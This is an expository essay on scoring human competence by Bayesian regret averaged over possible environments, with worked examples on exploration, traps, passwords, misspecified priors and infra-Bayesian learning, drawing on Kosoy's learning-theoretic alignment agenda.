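# Measuring human competence by regret over possible environments

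## Judging choices when the world is unknown

In decision theory and machine learning theory, regret is the utility that a decision-maker loses by not taking a better available option, whether or not they feel sorry about it. Computer scientists mostly use it to grade learning algorithms. A program starts with no information about its environment, and its regret is the total utility it loses as a result before it has learned enough to act well. People also start out not knowing things, such as which job will suit them or which doctor is good, and they find out by trying, usually losing something along the way. Anyone measuring how competently a person pursues their own goals therefore has to decide how to treat what the person could not have known. One answer is to calculate the person's regret in every environment they might have faced and take the average.

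In a simple example, a person chooses between two options each morning for ten days. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B pays 0.8 every day if the environment is "good" and 0.2 every day if it is "bad", and the person does not know which environment they are in. One person, the explorer, tries B on the first day and then sticks with whichever option pays more. Another, the stayer, chooses A every day. In the good environment, the explorer collects 8.0 and the stayer 5.0. In the bad environment, the explorer collects 4.7 (one payment of 0.2 and nine of 0.5) and the stayer 5.0.

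### The basic terms

An *environment* is a complete rule for what a person will observe and receive after each possible sequence of actions. The environment $\mu$ gives a probability $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ to every possible next observation $o$, given the next action $a$ and the history $h$ of everything the person has done and observed so far. The payments from A and B don't involve chance, but an environment can involve chance and can also respond to what the person did earlier. A 2025 primer, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates both with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. A lever may release seeds with a fixed probability, or it may always release them if the bird has just come from a different lever and only half the time otherwise.

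A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ for each action $a$, after every possible history $h$, including histories that never occur. For example, the explorer's policy includes staying with B after a payment of 0.8, even if the explorer lives in the bad environment and never sees such a payment.

A *utility function* $U$ assigns each possible history a number that measures how good that history is by the person's own standards. In the example, $U$ is the sum of the ten payments. Defining utility on histories is a simplification because, as Vanessa Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), people seem to care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria.

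A policy and an environment together fix how likely each history is, and therefore fix an expected utility:

$$V(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}[U(h)].$$

The *known-world optimum* is the best expected utility obtainable by someone told which environment is the true one:

$$V^*(\mu) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu).$$

It is 8.0 in the good environment (B every day) and 5.0 in the bad one (A every day). *Chained Information-Theoretic bounds and Tight Regret Rate for Linear Bandit Problems* (2024) describes the imaginary person who reaches this optimum as "omniscient", which is a useful reminder of how high the standard is. *Regret* is the distance from it:

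$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu) = V^*(\mu) - V(\pi,\mu).$$

Regret can never be negative, since nobody does better in expectation than a person who knows the environment and plans perfectly.

A *prior* $w$ is a probability distribution over environments held before any observation. With a prior in hand one can average the regret, and the result is the *Bayesian regret*:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,w) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu).$$

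The last term is the *Bayes-optimal policy*, the policy with the highest expected utility under a given prior, taking into account what the person can learn along the way. Under a half-and-half prior, this is the explorer's policy, entirely because of what the explorer learns. On the first day B yields 0.5 on average, the same as A, so a person who looked only one day ahead would be indifferent. But one trial of B reveals which environment the person is in, and the explorer then gets 0.8 or 0.5 a day for nine days, an average of 0.65 a day. This is 0.15 a day more than A yields, so the information adds 1.35 to expected utility. Delaying the trial would leave fewer days to use the information.

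Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), similarly remarks that a Bayes-optimal agent does explore when exploring is Bayes-optimal. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) stresses, in defining the term, that such an agent need not act as someone who knew the environment would. For example, the Bayes-optimal policy wastes a day on B in the bad environment. The same paper adds that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is generally intractable. The example with two options and ten days is easy to solve by hand, but for most real decisions, such as planning a career, the Bayes-optimal policy is a benchmark that no one could compute.

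### Two ways to score the same person

With these definitions the explorer and the stayer have the following scores.

| | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Bayesian regret, half-and-half prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try B once, then keep the better | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Always A | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose the environment is bad. An evaluator who compares each person with the known-world optimum gives the stayer a perfect score and marks the explorer down by 0.3. This ranking seems wrong, because the explorer looked once and acted on what they found, while the stayer had no evidence that B was poor. The stayer would have made the same choice in the good environment and lost ten times as much there as the explorer lost in the bad one. Averaging over the prior includes that possible loss and reverses the ranking, with an average loss of 0.15 for the explorer and 1.5 for the stayer.

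The explorer's 0.15 is also the lowest average anyone can get under a half-and-half prior, because any first-day choice is wrong in one of the two environments and loses 0.3 there. An evaluator who expected the explorer to match the known-world optimum would be asking for more than any amount of skill could achieve.

With enough people, an evaluator could get the averaged scores from observation alone. If the evaluator split a thousand explorers evenly between the two environments and did the same with a thousand stayers, the mean regret would again be 0.15 for the explorers and 1.5 for the stayers. The known-world score misleads when the evaluator judges competence from one person in one environment, because it then reflects luck as well as skill.

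The averaged score is harder to measure, however. The known-world score needs only the true environment and the person's behaviour in it, whereas the averaged score needs the person's whole policy, which nobody observes directly. That policy includes what they would have done if B had paid 0.8. Kosoy raises the same difficulty for any method that starts from a person's policy, since we can watch what people do over time but have to infer what they would do in other circumstances.

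The result also depends on the prior, but in this example an evaluator could be quite pessimistic about B and still rank the explorer first. Let $p$ be the probability of the good environment. The explorer's Bayesian regret is $0.3(1-p)$ and the stayer's is $3p$, so the explorer scores better whenever $p$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With 100 days instead of ten, the threshold falls to 1/101, because a one-day trial takes up a smaller share of the time.

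The evaluator averages a person's regret using a *reference prior*, which may differ from the person's *own prior*, the one they act on. A stayer who believes the chance of a good environment is 1 per cent makes the best choice under their own prior, but still has an average regret of 1.5 under a half-and-half reference prior.

Kosoy's more general reservation about averages is that a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average across a large collection of possible universes, but we observe only one, and the average doesn't explain why the agent should do well in that one. Learning theorists address this with regret bounds, which are proven upper limits on regret in each environment of some class. These bounds fail when the class contains traps, which Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as states that, once reached, force regret to grow in proportion to time.

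### Bayesian regret and expected utility

For a fixed prior and a fixed utility function, the policy with the least Bayesian regret is the policy with the most expected utility. The proof takes one line. Write out the definition and separate the two sums:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,w) = \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)V^*(\mu) \;-\; \sum_{\mu} w(\mu)V(\pi,\mu).$$

The first sum, the average known-world optimum, does not contain $\pi$, so it is the same for every policy. Any increase in the second sum therefore reduces the regret by the same amount. In the example, the first sum is the average of 8.0 and 5.0, or 6.5. Subtracting the explorer's expected utility of 6.35 and the stayer's of 5.0 from 6.5 again gives regrets of 0.15 and 1.5. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) contains the same derivation for a decision-maker who must choose using data already collected, and Kosoy also notes the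 equivalence.

So a person who wants to choose well can maximize expected utility and ignore regret over a prior. Regret is useful for grading choices. An expected utility of 6.35 means little on its own, because one cannot tell whether 6.35 is high. A regret of 0.15 is measured from a fixed zero, the performance of someone who knew everything relevant and planned perfectly. Adding a constant to all utilities changes the expected utility but not the regret. Multiplying all utilities by ten also multiplies the regret by ten, so two people's regrets are comparable only if the evaluator can put their utilities on a common scale.

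Another difference is that expected utility depends only on the overall probabilities of what will happen, while regret also depends on how the evaluator divides those probabilities between ignorance about which environment is the real one and chance within an environment. Suppose that a hidden coin toss before the first day decides whether B yields 0.8 or 0.2, and that the evaluator counts the toss as part of a single environment. Someone who knows this environment knows that there is a coin but not how it fell, so the best they can do is try B once, for an expected total of 6.35. The explorer's regret drops from 0.15 to zero and the stayer's from 1.5 to 1.35, although what either of them will experience hasn't changed.

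Kosoy uses the usual terms for this distinction, calling uncertainty about which hypothesis is true "epistemic" and the randomness inside a hypothesis "aleatoric". Only epistemic uncertainty counts towards the unavoidable part of Bayesian regret. The gap between the two people is 1.35 under both descriptions, which suggests that comparisons between people who share a utility function are more reliable than absolute scores.

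Many theorists use regret without any prior. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts the Bayes-optimal agent with one that minimises its maximum regret, meaning its regret in whichever environment is worst for it. The second approach needs no prior, and it can cope with environments that change or even work against the learner. In the example, it means trying B on the first day with probability 10/11 and otherwise taking A throughout. That policy has a regret of 3/11, about 0.27, in either environment, slightly better than the explorer's worst case of 0.3. Here the two approaches nearly agree. They differ more when the worst environment is very unlikely, because a worst-case score still gives it full weight. An average weights it by its probability, which requires a prior.

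### Why a score for competence needs ignorance in it

The practical motive for this comes from attempts to infer what people want from what they do, a problem computer scientists call *inverse reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act so as to collect reward. The inverse problem is to watch someone act and infer the reward function (utility, counted step by step) they are pursuing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose aims were to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent meant to behave well in some domain.

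Inferring what a person wants from their behavior requires an assumption about how good they are at getting it. A man who walks into a lamp post may have meant to or may not have been looking, and his path alone doesn't show which. Ng and Russell's original proposal assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally, and selected the reward function under which the demonstrator's total reward beats that of every alternative policy by a margin. That assumption is reasonable for an expert. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object that people are often still learning while the observer collects the data. In their example, the user of a film recommender samples a range of genres before finding out that they enjoy thrillers most, so treating the early choices as near-optimal would mean assuming the user already knew this.

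Suppose an observer knows which environment the explorer and the stayer are in, but not what they like, and assumes that they also know the environment and choose near-optimally. In the good environment, the stayer picks A ten times out of ten. The observer concludes that the stayer likes what A delivers better than what B delivers, which is backwards, since B would have been better for the stayer by 0.3 a day. In the bad environment, the explorer picks B once and then A nine times. The observer has to dismiss the first choice as a slip or a passing whim, although it was the most sensible of the ten.

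Allowing for ignorance removes the second mistake but does not by itself remove the first. Someone who chooses A ten times may be a poor explorer who would enjoy B, a pessimist about B, or someone who prefers A. A regret score lets the observer measure how much incompetence each explanation requires. Under the half-and-half prior, the poor-explorer explanation requires a regret score of 1.5.

A more radical version of the difficulty is that, for any policy, one can invent a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, which makes the policy Bayes-optimal under every prior. Kosoy reports that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued on such grounds that behaviour alone can never reveal a utility function. She disagrees, and her reply relies on penalising contrived utility functions for their complexity. But the objection shows that low regret proves nothing without some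 limit on which utility functions are admissible.

### Where the idea comes from

Kosoy set out her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2018. It aims to give a mathematical foundation to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Its main tool is regret, which she defined as above, as the difference between the expected utility an algorithm obtains and what it would obtain if the environment were known beforehand. She hoped that a suitable regret bound would eventually serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence. She also proposed defining values in terms of intelligence, so that an agent has certain values if it is intelligent with respect to them, though she added that this definition might have to be looser to fit real agents.

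She also conjectured that human values are well defined under some simple theory of imperfect rationality, and sketched the flaws in an agent that the theory would have to allow for. The agent's prior may lack some hypotheses, and its choices may contain a lot of random noise. Events may also corrupt the agent irreversibly, as long as this rarely happens when others leave it alone.

The 2023 restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, makes the link to people explicit. Among its key problems is a "descriptive" theory of agents, a theory for determining whether a system that is far from ideal is an agent and what its goals are. The first application on Kosoy's list is value learning, "by regarding humans as agents". She anticipates the objection that humans are too irrational to have utility functions, and finds the evidence for it from behavioural economics unconvincing. She argues that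 people who learn they have been behaving irrationally tend to change what they do, which suggests that their lapses come from limited computation, limited information or noise rather than from what they fundamentally want. This argument has some force as an interpretation of the evidence, but whether people's errors shrink in that way is an empirical question, and she offers no data on it.

None of these texts proposes measuring human competence by regret over possible environments. In 2023 Kosoy discussed Bayesian regret mainly to separate structure that a learner can discover from random information, such as a password, that it can only guess. Her formula for how agent-like a policy is uses expected utility and description complexity, not regret. In a separate online exchange, she claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the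 limit, relative to some natural prior. That comes close to making regret over a prior the test of competence, but the claim is about algorithms, not people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply regret to a human learner, but they measure it against a single true reward function rather than averaging over environments the person might have faced.

Scoring a person's competence by regret over a prior therefore combines two existing ideas. The formula is standard in Bayesian reinforcement learning, and the idea of treating people as imperfect agents whose values can be inferred comes from Kosoy. The combination may well be natural, but Kosoy can be cited only for the parts, so combining them needs its own justification.

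## What a regret bound promises, and where it fails

In the example with two options, the explorer never loses more than 0.3 compared with someone who knows the environment, whether there are ten days or ten thousand. The stayer, in the good environment, loses 0.3 every day. The explorer's ceiling of 0.3 is a *regret bound*, which formally consists of a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ and a function $f$ such that

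$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu) \le f(T) \quad \text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $T$ is the horizon, the number of days or decisions. If $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per day goes to zero as the horizon gets longer. Theorists call a learner with this property a *no-regret learner*, although its total regret may go on growing.

Calling a person competent because they satisfy a regret bound means that they would learn enough, soon enough, in any environment in the class. The choice of class matters because a nurse might meet a demanding bound over hospital wards and none over stock exchanges. Speed matters too, because a guarantee of learning eventually means little for a person with forty working years. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that a learner can postpone its longest computations until it has so much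 data that their running time is small by comparison, and its average regret will still go to zero. They therefore require regret to stay below a multiple of $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$.

### Every environment, or the average one

A ceiling that holds in every environment of a class also holds on average, under any prior over that class. The reverse inference is much weaker. If a policy's Bayesian regret under the prior $w$ is at most $c$, then, because regret is never negative, all one can conclude about a particular environment is

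$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu) \le \frac{c}{w(\mu)}.$$

A person's regret in an environment with a prior weight of one in a thousand could be a thousand times their average regret. They can therefore have an excellent average score and still do very badly in the environment they live in, if the prior made it improbable.

Kosoy wants the stronger guarantee partly because, she argues, we live in one universe and not in an average of many. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two more reasons. One is that it fits her account of learning, in which an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent has then learned which environment is real when it acts as well there as if it had known all along, and a regret bound limits how long that takes.

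Kosoy's other reason is that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans also do reasonably well at writing code and designing rockets. This would be surprisingly lucky if human minds were only tuned to do well on average across ancestral conditions, so she takes it as a hint that some guarantee holds over a far wider class of environments.

When Kosoy first made this argument in 2018, a commenter suggested that intelligence might instead be a large collection of tricks, each slightly useful over a fairly broad range of tasks. The commenter compared it to the human body, which has no simple core but many features that help with many kinds of manipulation. Kosoy replied that the body does have a simple core (a spine, jointed limbs, fingers) and that probably only a few of the tricks matter if one measures performance coarsely. Either explanation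 would account for the rockets, so they are evidence of broad competence but don't establish anything as strong as a regret bound. Rocket engineers also learn most of what they know from others, so any guarantee belongs partly to their teachers. An evaluator who credits it to one engineer should count the teaching as part of the environment.

### How much a good learner must lose

Theorists have worked out the rates most fully for *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which a person chooses repeatedly among fixed options and nothing carries over from one day to the next except what they have learned. The A/B example is a bandit problem without noise, which is why a single trial of B settles everything. Suppose instead that there are $K$ options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and vary from day to day by chance. The lowest ceiling that any learner can guarantee then has the form

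$$f(T) = C\sqrt{KT},$$

with $C$ a modest constant.

The square root comes from the difficulty of telling similar options apart. If two options differ by $\Delta$ on average, it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials to see the difference through the noise. A large difference shows up quickly, and the total loss before then is about $\Delta \times 1/\Delta^2 = 1/\Delta$. When the difference is as small as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the whole horizon is barely long enough to detect it, and the person may take the worse option about half the time, for a total loss of order $\sqrt{T}$. Smaller differences are harder to detect but lead to less total loss. The factor $K$ appears because having more options leaves fewer days to try each one.

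Quadrupling the horizon thus doubles the total loss and halves the loss per day. Kosoy and Pathak restate the known result that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in linear bandits, where each option is a point in a ball and its average payoff is a linear function of its position. An evaluator therefore can't reasonably demand a better guarantee in such problems. A person who still can't tell after many years which of two similar jobs suits them better may be learning as fast as anyone could.

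One method with good guarantees is *posterior sampling*, which works as follows.

1. Start with a prior over environments.
2. Draw one environment at random, with the probabilities that current beliefs assign.
3. Follow the policy that would be best in that environment, for a day in a bandit problem or for a longer spell if actions have delayed effects.
4. Update the beliefs on what happened, using Bayes' rule, and go back to step 2.

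Posterior sampling explores because it acts on each possibility with the probability it assigns to it. In the A/B example with a half-and-half prior, it in effect tosses a coin each morning until B comes up. This wastes about one day on A in the good environment and one day on B in the bad one, so the regret is about 0.3 in each, twice the explorer's average of 0.15. Posterior sampling isn't Bayes-optimal, but it doesn't have to plan how to learn.

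The same example shows that regret in one environment can be far higher than the average. If the good environment has a probability of only 1 per cent and the horizon is very long, the posterior sampler's Bayesian regret stays below 0.6. But if the environment turns out to be good, the sampler spends about 99 days on A before first trying B, and loses 29.7.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy found a ceiling on average regret that depends on how much there is to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites it as the model for the kind of bound Kosoy would like in general. For posterior sampling with $K$ options and payoffs between 0 and 1, it is

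$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi,w) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,K\,H\,T}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the prior over which option is best. It is zero if the prior already settles the question and $\ln K$ if all $K$ options are equally likely to be the best. Under posterior sampling, a person expects to learn a lot on any day when the expected loss is large. If $r_t$ is the expected regret on day $t$ and $I_t$ is the expected reduction in entropy that day, then $r_t^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2} K I_t$. The reductions add up to at most $H$, because entropy starts at $H$ and can't fall below zero. Summing over days and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound.

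In the A/B example with even odds, $H$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Over 1,000 days, the bound on regret is 26, while the stayer's average regret is 150 and the posterior sampler's true regret is 0.3. The bound is loose here because it also covers noisy payoffs. If the person starts out 99 per cent sure which option is best, $H$ falls to 0.056 and the bound to 7.5. Good prior information therefore lowers the regret an evaluator should tolerate, provided the information is right on average.

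### Long horizons and irreversible choices

The thresholds of 1/11 for ten days and 1/101 for a hundred follow a general rule. Over $T$ days the stayer's Bayesian regret is $0.3\,T p$, with $p$ again the probability of the good environment, while the explorer's stays at $0.3(1-p)$. Trying B is therefore better whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

With ten thousand days left, never trying B is reasonable only if the person is more than 99.99 per cent sure that B is bad. Over a long horizon, never exploring is reasonable only with an extreme prior, which limits how much our judgement of the person's competence depends on the choice of prior.

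The argument assumes that the person can go back to A the next day. Suppose that trying B commits them for $m$ days. In the bad environment the trial now costs $0.3m$, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{m}{T+m}.$$

For a one-year contract at the start of a forty-year career, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. If the commitment is for life, $m$ equals $T$ and the threshold is 1/2 at every horizon. More time then no longer favours exploration, because it increases the loss from a mistake as much as the gain from a success.

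In the irreversible case, too, no regret bound can grow more slowly than $T$. A teaches the person nothing about B, so they can only decide how many days to spend on A before switching for good. In the good environment they lose 0.3 for each day on A, and in the bad one they lose 0.3 for each day on B. The two regrets add up to $0.3T$, so at least one of them is $0.15T$ or more whatever the person does.

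### Traps

Committing for life to a bad B is a mild example of a trap. Kosoy gave a starker one in the discussion of her 2018 outline. A panel has two buttons, one of which sends you to Heaven and the other to Hell. You can't check which is which, and if you don't press one within a minute, you go to Hell automatically. Suppose Heaven is worth 1 a day and Hell 0. A person who presses the left button with probability $q$, and otherwise the right, has a regret over $T$ days of $(1-q)T$ if the left button leads to Heaven and $qT$ if the right one does, so no policy keeps both below $T/2$.

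In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses an equivalent pair of environments to show that even an ideal agent fails. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises expected utility under a prior that covers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. It satisfies no regret bound over that class, because the class contains pairs like Heaven and Hell. Kosoy regards this as a defect in how theorists define such guarantees, not in the agent.

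For judging people, that seems right. Someone who pressed the wrong button has shown no incompetence. An average over the two environments copes with the case: with even odds, anyone who presses a button has a Bayesian regret of $T/2$, the lowest possible, and anyone who dithers until the minute is up has $T$. The bound fails to certify the person who acted sensibly, while the averaged score still tells them apart from the ditherer. (Whether there is a trap at all depends on where the evaluator draws the line between ignorance and chance, since a coin toss inside a single environment would remove it.)

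Traps can also cause methods that work well elsewhere to fail. The commenter asked what posterior sampling would do if it gave a 5 per cent probability to nuclear war having good consequences. It would start a war in about one episode out of twenty. Kosoy answered that the sampler's initial behaviour would probably lead it to discard the pro-war hypothesis before it started a war, and suggested that one might formalise this. But in the irreversible version of the A/B example, the person gets no evidence about B while taking A. If they use posterior sampling and give B a 5 per cent chance of being good, they have a 64 per cent chance of committing to it within twenty days.

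How people avoid traps is less clear. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that children trust their parents to keep them out of danger while they explore, and that humanity as a whole happens to live in a fairly favourable environment, where it is hard for a small group to ruin everything. On this view, some of what looks like competence at avoiding disaster is luck. The commenter thought this underestimated human reasoning. People understood the danger of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and dealt with them, and nobody learns about nuclear war by trial and error.

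### Whether to keep regret bounds at all

The commenter proposed keeping both button environments in the prior and giving up the guarantee. In the commenter's view, an agent should have a fixed prior and maximise expected utility under it. Asymptotic optimality means that, over long horizons, an agent's performance approaches the best it could achieve if it knew its environment. The commenter thought this was reasonable to demand for limited optimisation problems, but not for steering a civilisation.

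Kosoy accepted that one could define intelligence by Bayes-optimality alone, but thought it would be a mistake, partly for computational reasons. She knew of feasible algorithms that approach Bayes-optimality when there are no traps, and suspected, without proof, that none existed in general. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that, with traps, merely approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even for a small number of environments that involve no chance. Computer scientists therefore expect no efficient general method to exist.

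She also asked why intelligent agents outcompete creatures that rely on instinct, and why evolution in a restricted environment should have produced general intelligence. Both facts are easier to explain if intelligence works in most environments than if it works only on average. The commenter replied that evolution tries many simple priors and could well have found one that suits our world, so an animal with that prior would do well here but not necessarily elsewhere. The commenter conceded that this doesn't explain why any simple prior suits our universe.

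Kosoy's best example was what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell will never lift the arm, so it will never find out whether this is true. Its behavior is still Bayes-optimal under its own prior. She added that some optimism has worked well in the past, since the scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions could hardly have known that the results would be harmless.

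Judging people by their own priors alone fails because a paranoid person who never lifts an arm would get a perfect mark. This objection is weaker when the evaluator averages regret over a chosen reference prior. If that prior gives the Hell hypothesis a tiny weight, refusing to move the arm has a high average regret, unless Hell is so bad that even the tiny weight dominates the sum. The evaluator can therefore keep the average and use a regret bound as additional evidence in environments without traps.

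### Counting only what could be discovered safely

Kosoy's proposed repair for traps, the "Expanding Safety Envelope", changes the benchmark. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she assumes that the agent starts with some actions it knows to be safe. Trying those may reveal other safe actions, and trying the new ones may reveal more. The theory would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered to be safe in this way. She offers this as a research direction and doesn't prove a theorem about it. She expects that, with a rich prior, discovery can at best be approximate.

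This standard would not penalise a person for leaving an unknown mushroom uneaten, but it would penalise them for ignoring a neighbour who could identify it. In the irreversible A/B example, the person cannot safely find out whether B is safe, so they have no regret if they stay with A. If someone offers a free one-day trial of B, the person can find out, and refusing the trial adds 0.3 a day to their regret in the good environment.

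The standard is too lenient towards caution in other cases. When B is irreversible and 99 per cent likely to be good, a person who stays with A still gets a perfect score, although their Bayesian regret is almost $0.3T$. Most people would marry or have an operation at those odds. Restricting the benchmark to safe discoveries makes sense when the bad outcome is catastrophic, but an ordinary average already accounts for that if the utilities are right.

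Kosoy's other line of work on traps is closer to the commenter's point about reasoning. A "metacognitive" agent can run programs and observe their output as well as act on the outside world. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so the agent can learn by computing before it risks acting. Kosoy lists this among her group's main areas of work in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request. She speculates that the model might apply to conscious human reasoning. If so, an evaluator would have to count thinking as a kind of exploration, and failing to think before an irreversible step as a failure to explore.

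### The password game

Some environments without traps are simple to describe but nearly impossible to learn. Kosoy's example is a terminal that accepts a password one binary digit at a time. The agent can recover from a wrong password by starting over, so no mistake is irreversible, and the right password takes it to a state where it can keep receiving a reward for as long as it likes.

A password of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities. A person who tries them in order needs about half a million attempts on average, or ten million keystrokes, and each extra digit roughly doubles the number of attempts. Yet the environment's description complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is small, because the program needs only a short set of rules and the 20 digits. Its *diameter*, the largest number of steps an informed person ever needs to get from one state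 to another, is only 39. After a wrong first digit, that person must enter 19 more before the terminal restarts, and then the 20 correct ones.

Kosoy had hoped for a regret bound that grows modestly with description complexity and diameter and more slowly than the horizon. The password game rules this out. If the password has $n$ digits and the horizon is $2^n$ keystrokes, the person can make at most $2^n/n$ attempts. Their chance of success is therefore at most $1/n$, so for long passwords their expected regret is almost the entire horizon. The bound would be a power of $n$ times $2^n$ raised to an exponent less than one, which is a vanishing fraction of $2^n$ as $n$ grows.

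Nobody would call a person incompetent for failing to guess a random password. The averaged score is consistent with this judgment, because under a uniform prior every systematic guesser has the same Bayesian regret, and nobody can do better. The score can still reveal poor search, since a person who guesses at random and forgets what they have tried needs about twice as many attempts on average. If most passwords are birthdays, a competent person should notice and try those first, which takes at most 366 guesses.

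To get a bound that reflects this difference, Kosoy would require an agent to learn an environment's structure quickly, but not random information such as the password. She has not yet proved such a bound. If we judged people this way, we would excuse them for not knowing arbitrary facts but hold them responsible for missing patterns, much as teachers and employers already do.

### When the truth is not in the prior

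Every guarantee so far assumes that the true environment belongs to the class. Learning theorists call this assumption *realizability*, and it can easily fail. Suppose that B is an acquired taste that pays 0.2 the first day a person chooses it and 0.8 each day they choose it after that. The explorer considers only "always 0.8" and "always 0.2". After one day they are certain that B is bad, so they return to A for good and never learn otherwise. Over ten days the explorer collects 4.7, the stayer 5.0, and someone who knew the environment 7.4. The explorer's regret is now 2.7 and grows by 0.3 with each extra day.

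No real agent can avoid failures of this kind. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that an agent can generally work only with hypotheses it has the resources to simulate, and that the world is more complicated than the agent. The problem is worse when the world includes other people. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, the calculation never ends. Kosoy and Pathak describe the difficulty in terms of regret. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if both players use that strategy, both of their assumptions are false.

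Priors of the kind defined so far cover only environments that respond to what a person has done, but employers, lenders and friends also respond to what they expect the person to do in circumstances that never arise. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the example of drivers who anticipate an autonomous vehicle's driving style. The researchers warn that a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses don't include the true one can become confidently wrong, with no limit on its regret.

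The evaluator may have the same problem as the person. If the reference prior omits acquired tastes, the explorer will get an excellent average score, because the average leaves out the kind of environment in which the explorer fails. The usual remedy, called *agnostic* learning, is to require only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in some given class. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are hard to obtain beyond simple prediction tasks, and that in reinforcement learning they usually require an impractical amount of data. A related approach allows regret to grow in proportion to the horizon, at a rate that depends on how far the truth is from the nearest hypothesis. A person would then lose marks each day according to how wrong their best available hypothesis was.

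### Judging people against what they could guarantee

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows incomplete hypotheses. Instead of a single probability distribution over an action's outcomes, such a hypothesis gives a set of distributions without claiming which one applies. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but describing the behaviour of the people in the house requires a set of distributions, and that behaviour may depend on how the robot treated them earlier.

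Let $M(a)$ be the set of distributions that hypothesis $M$ allows after action $a$, and let $r$ be the reward. The value of the hypothesis is the highest expected reward that a person could guarantee by knowing it:

$$V_M = \max_a \min_{P \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

Infra-Bayesian regret over $T$ rounds is $T V_M$ minus the expected total reward, where nature can pick any allowed distribution in each round. The benchmark $T V_M$ is lower than the known-world optimum because it compares the person with someone who knows a true regularity but not the whole environment. In a favorable environment a person can exceed this benchmark, so regret can be negative.

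Theorists now have rates for this kind of regret too. Kosoy's master's thesis, which she summarises in *linear infra bayesian bandits*, obtained an early bound for a generalisation of linear bandits. Appel and Kosoy improved it and extended the theory to sequences of episodes with several steps each. For those, their ceiling is of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is now the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. The best earlier ceiling grew as $T^{2/3}$. So at least in these settings, allowing nature to behave arbitrarily within a set does not slow learning beyond the usual square root, although the algorithm needs too much computation to be practical.

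Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle efficiently. The options and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints linking options to average outcomes. Their simpler warm-up algorithm keeps a set of possible average outcomes for each option and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It repeats that option for $n$ rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the set, the algorithm enlarges the set to include it. This can happen only a limited number of times, and noise in the averages adds about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the regret per round, so the total regret is of order $n + T/\sqrt{n}$. Choosing $n = T^{2/3}$ gives $T^{2/3}$, and a refined version reaches $\sqrt{T}$. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard.

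Experiments remain small. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with a handful of outcomes and no changing state, and tested it on toy problems chosen to suit the method. They report lower worst-case regret than for standard learners when the environment involves uncertainty without probabilities. Their agent also does well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars.

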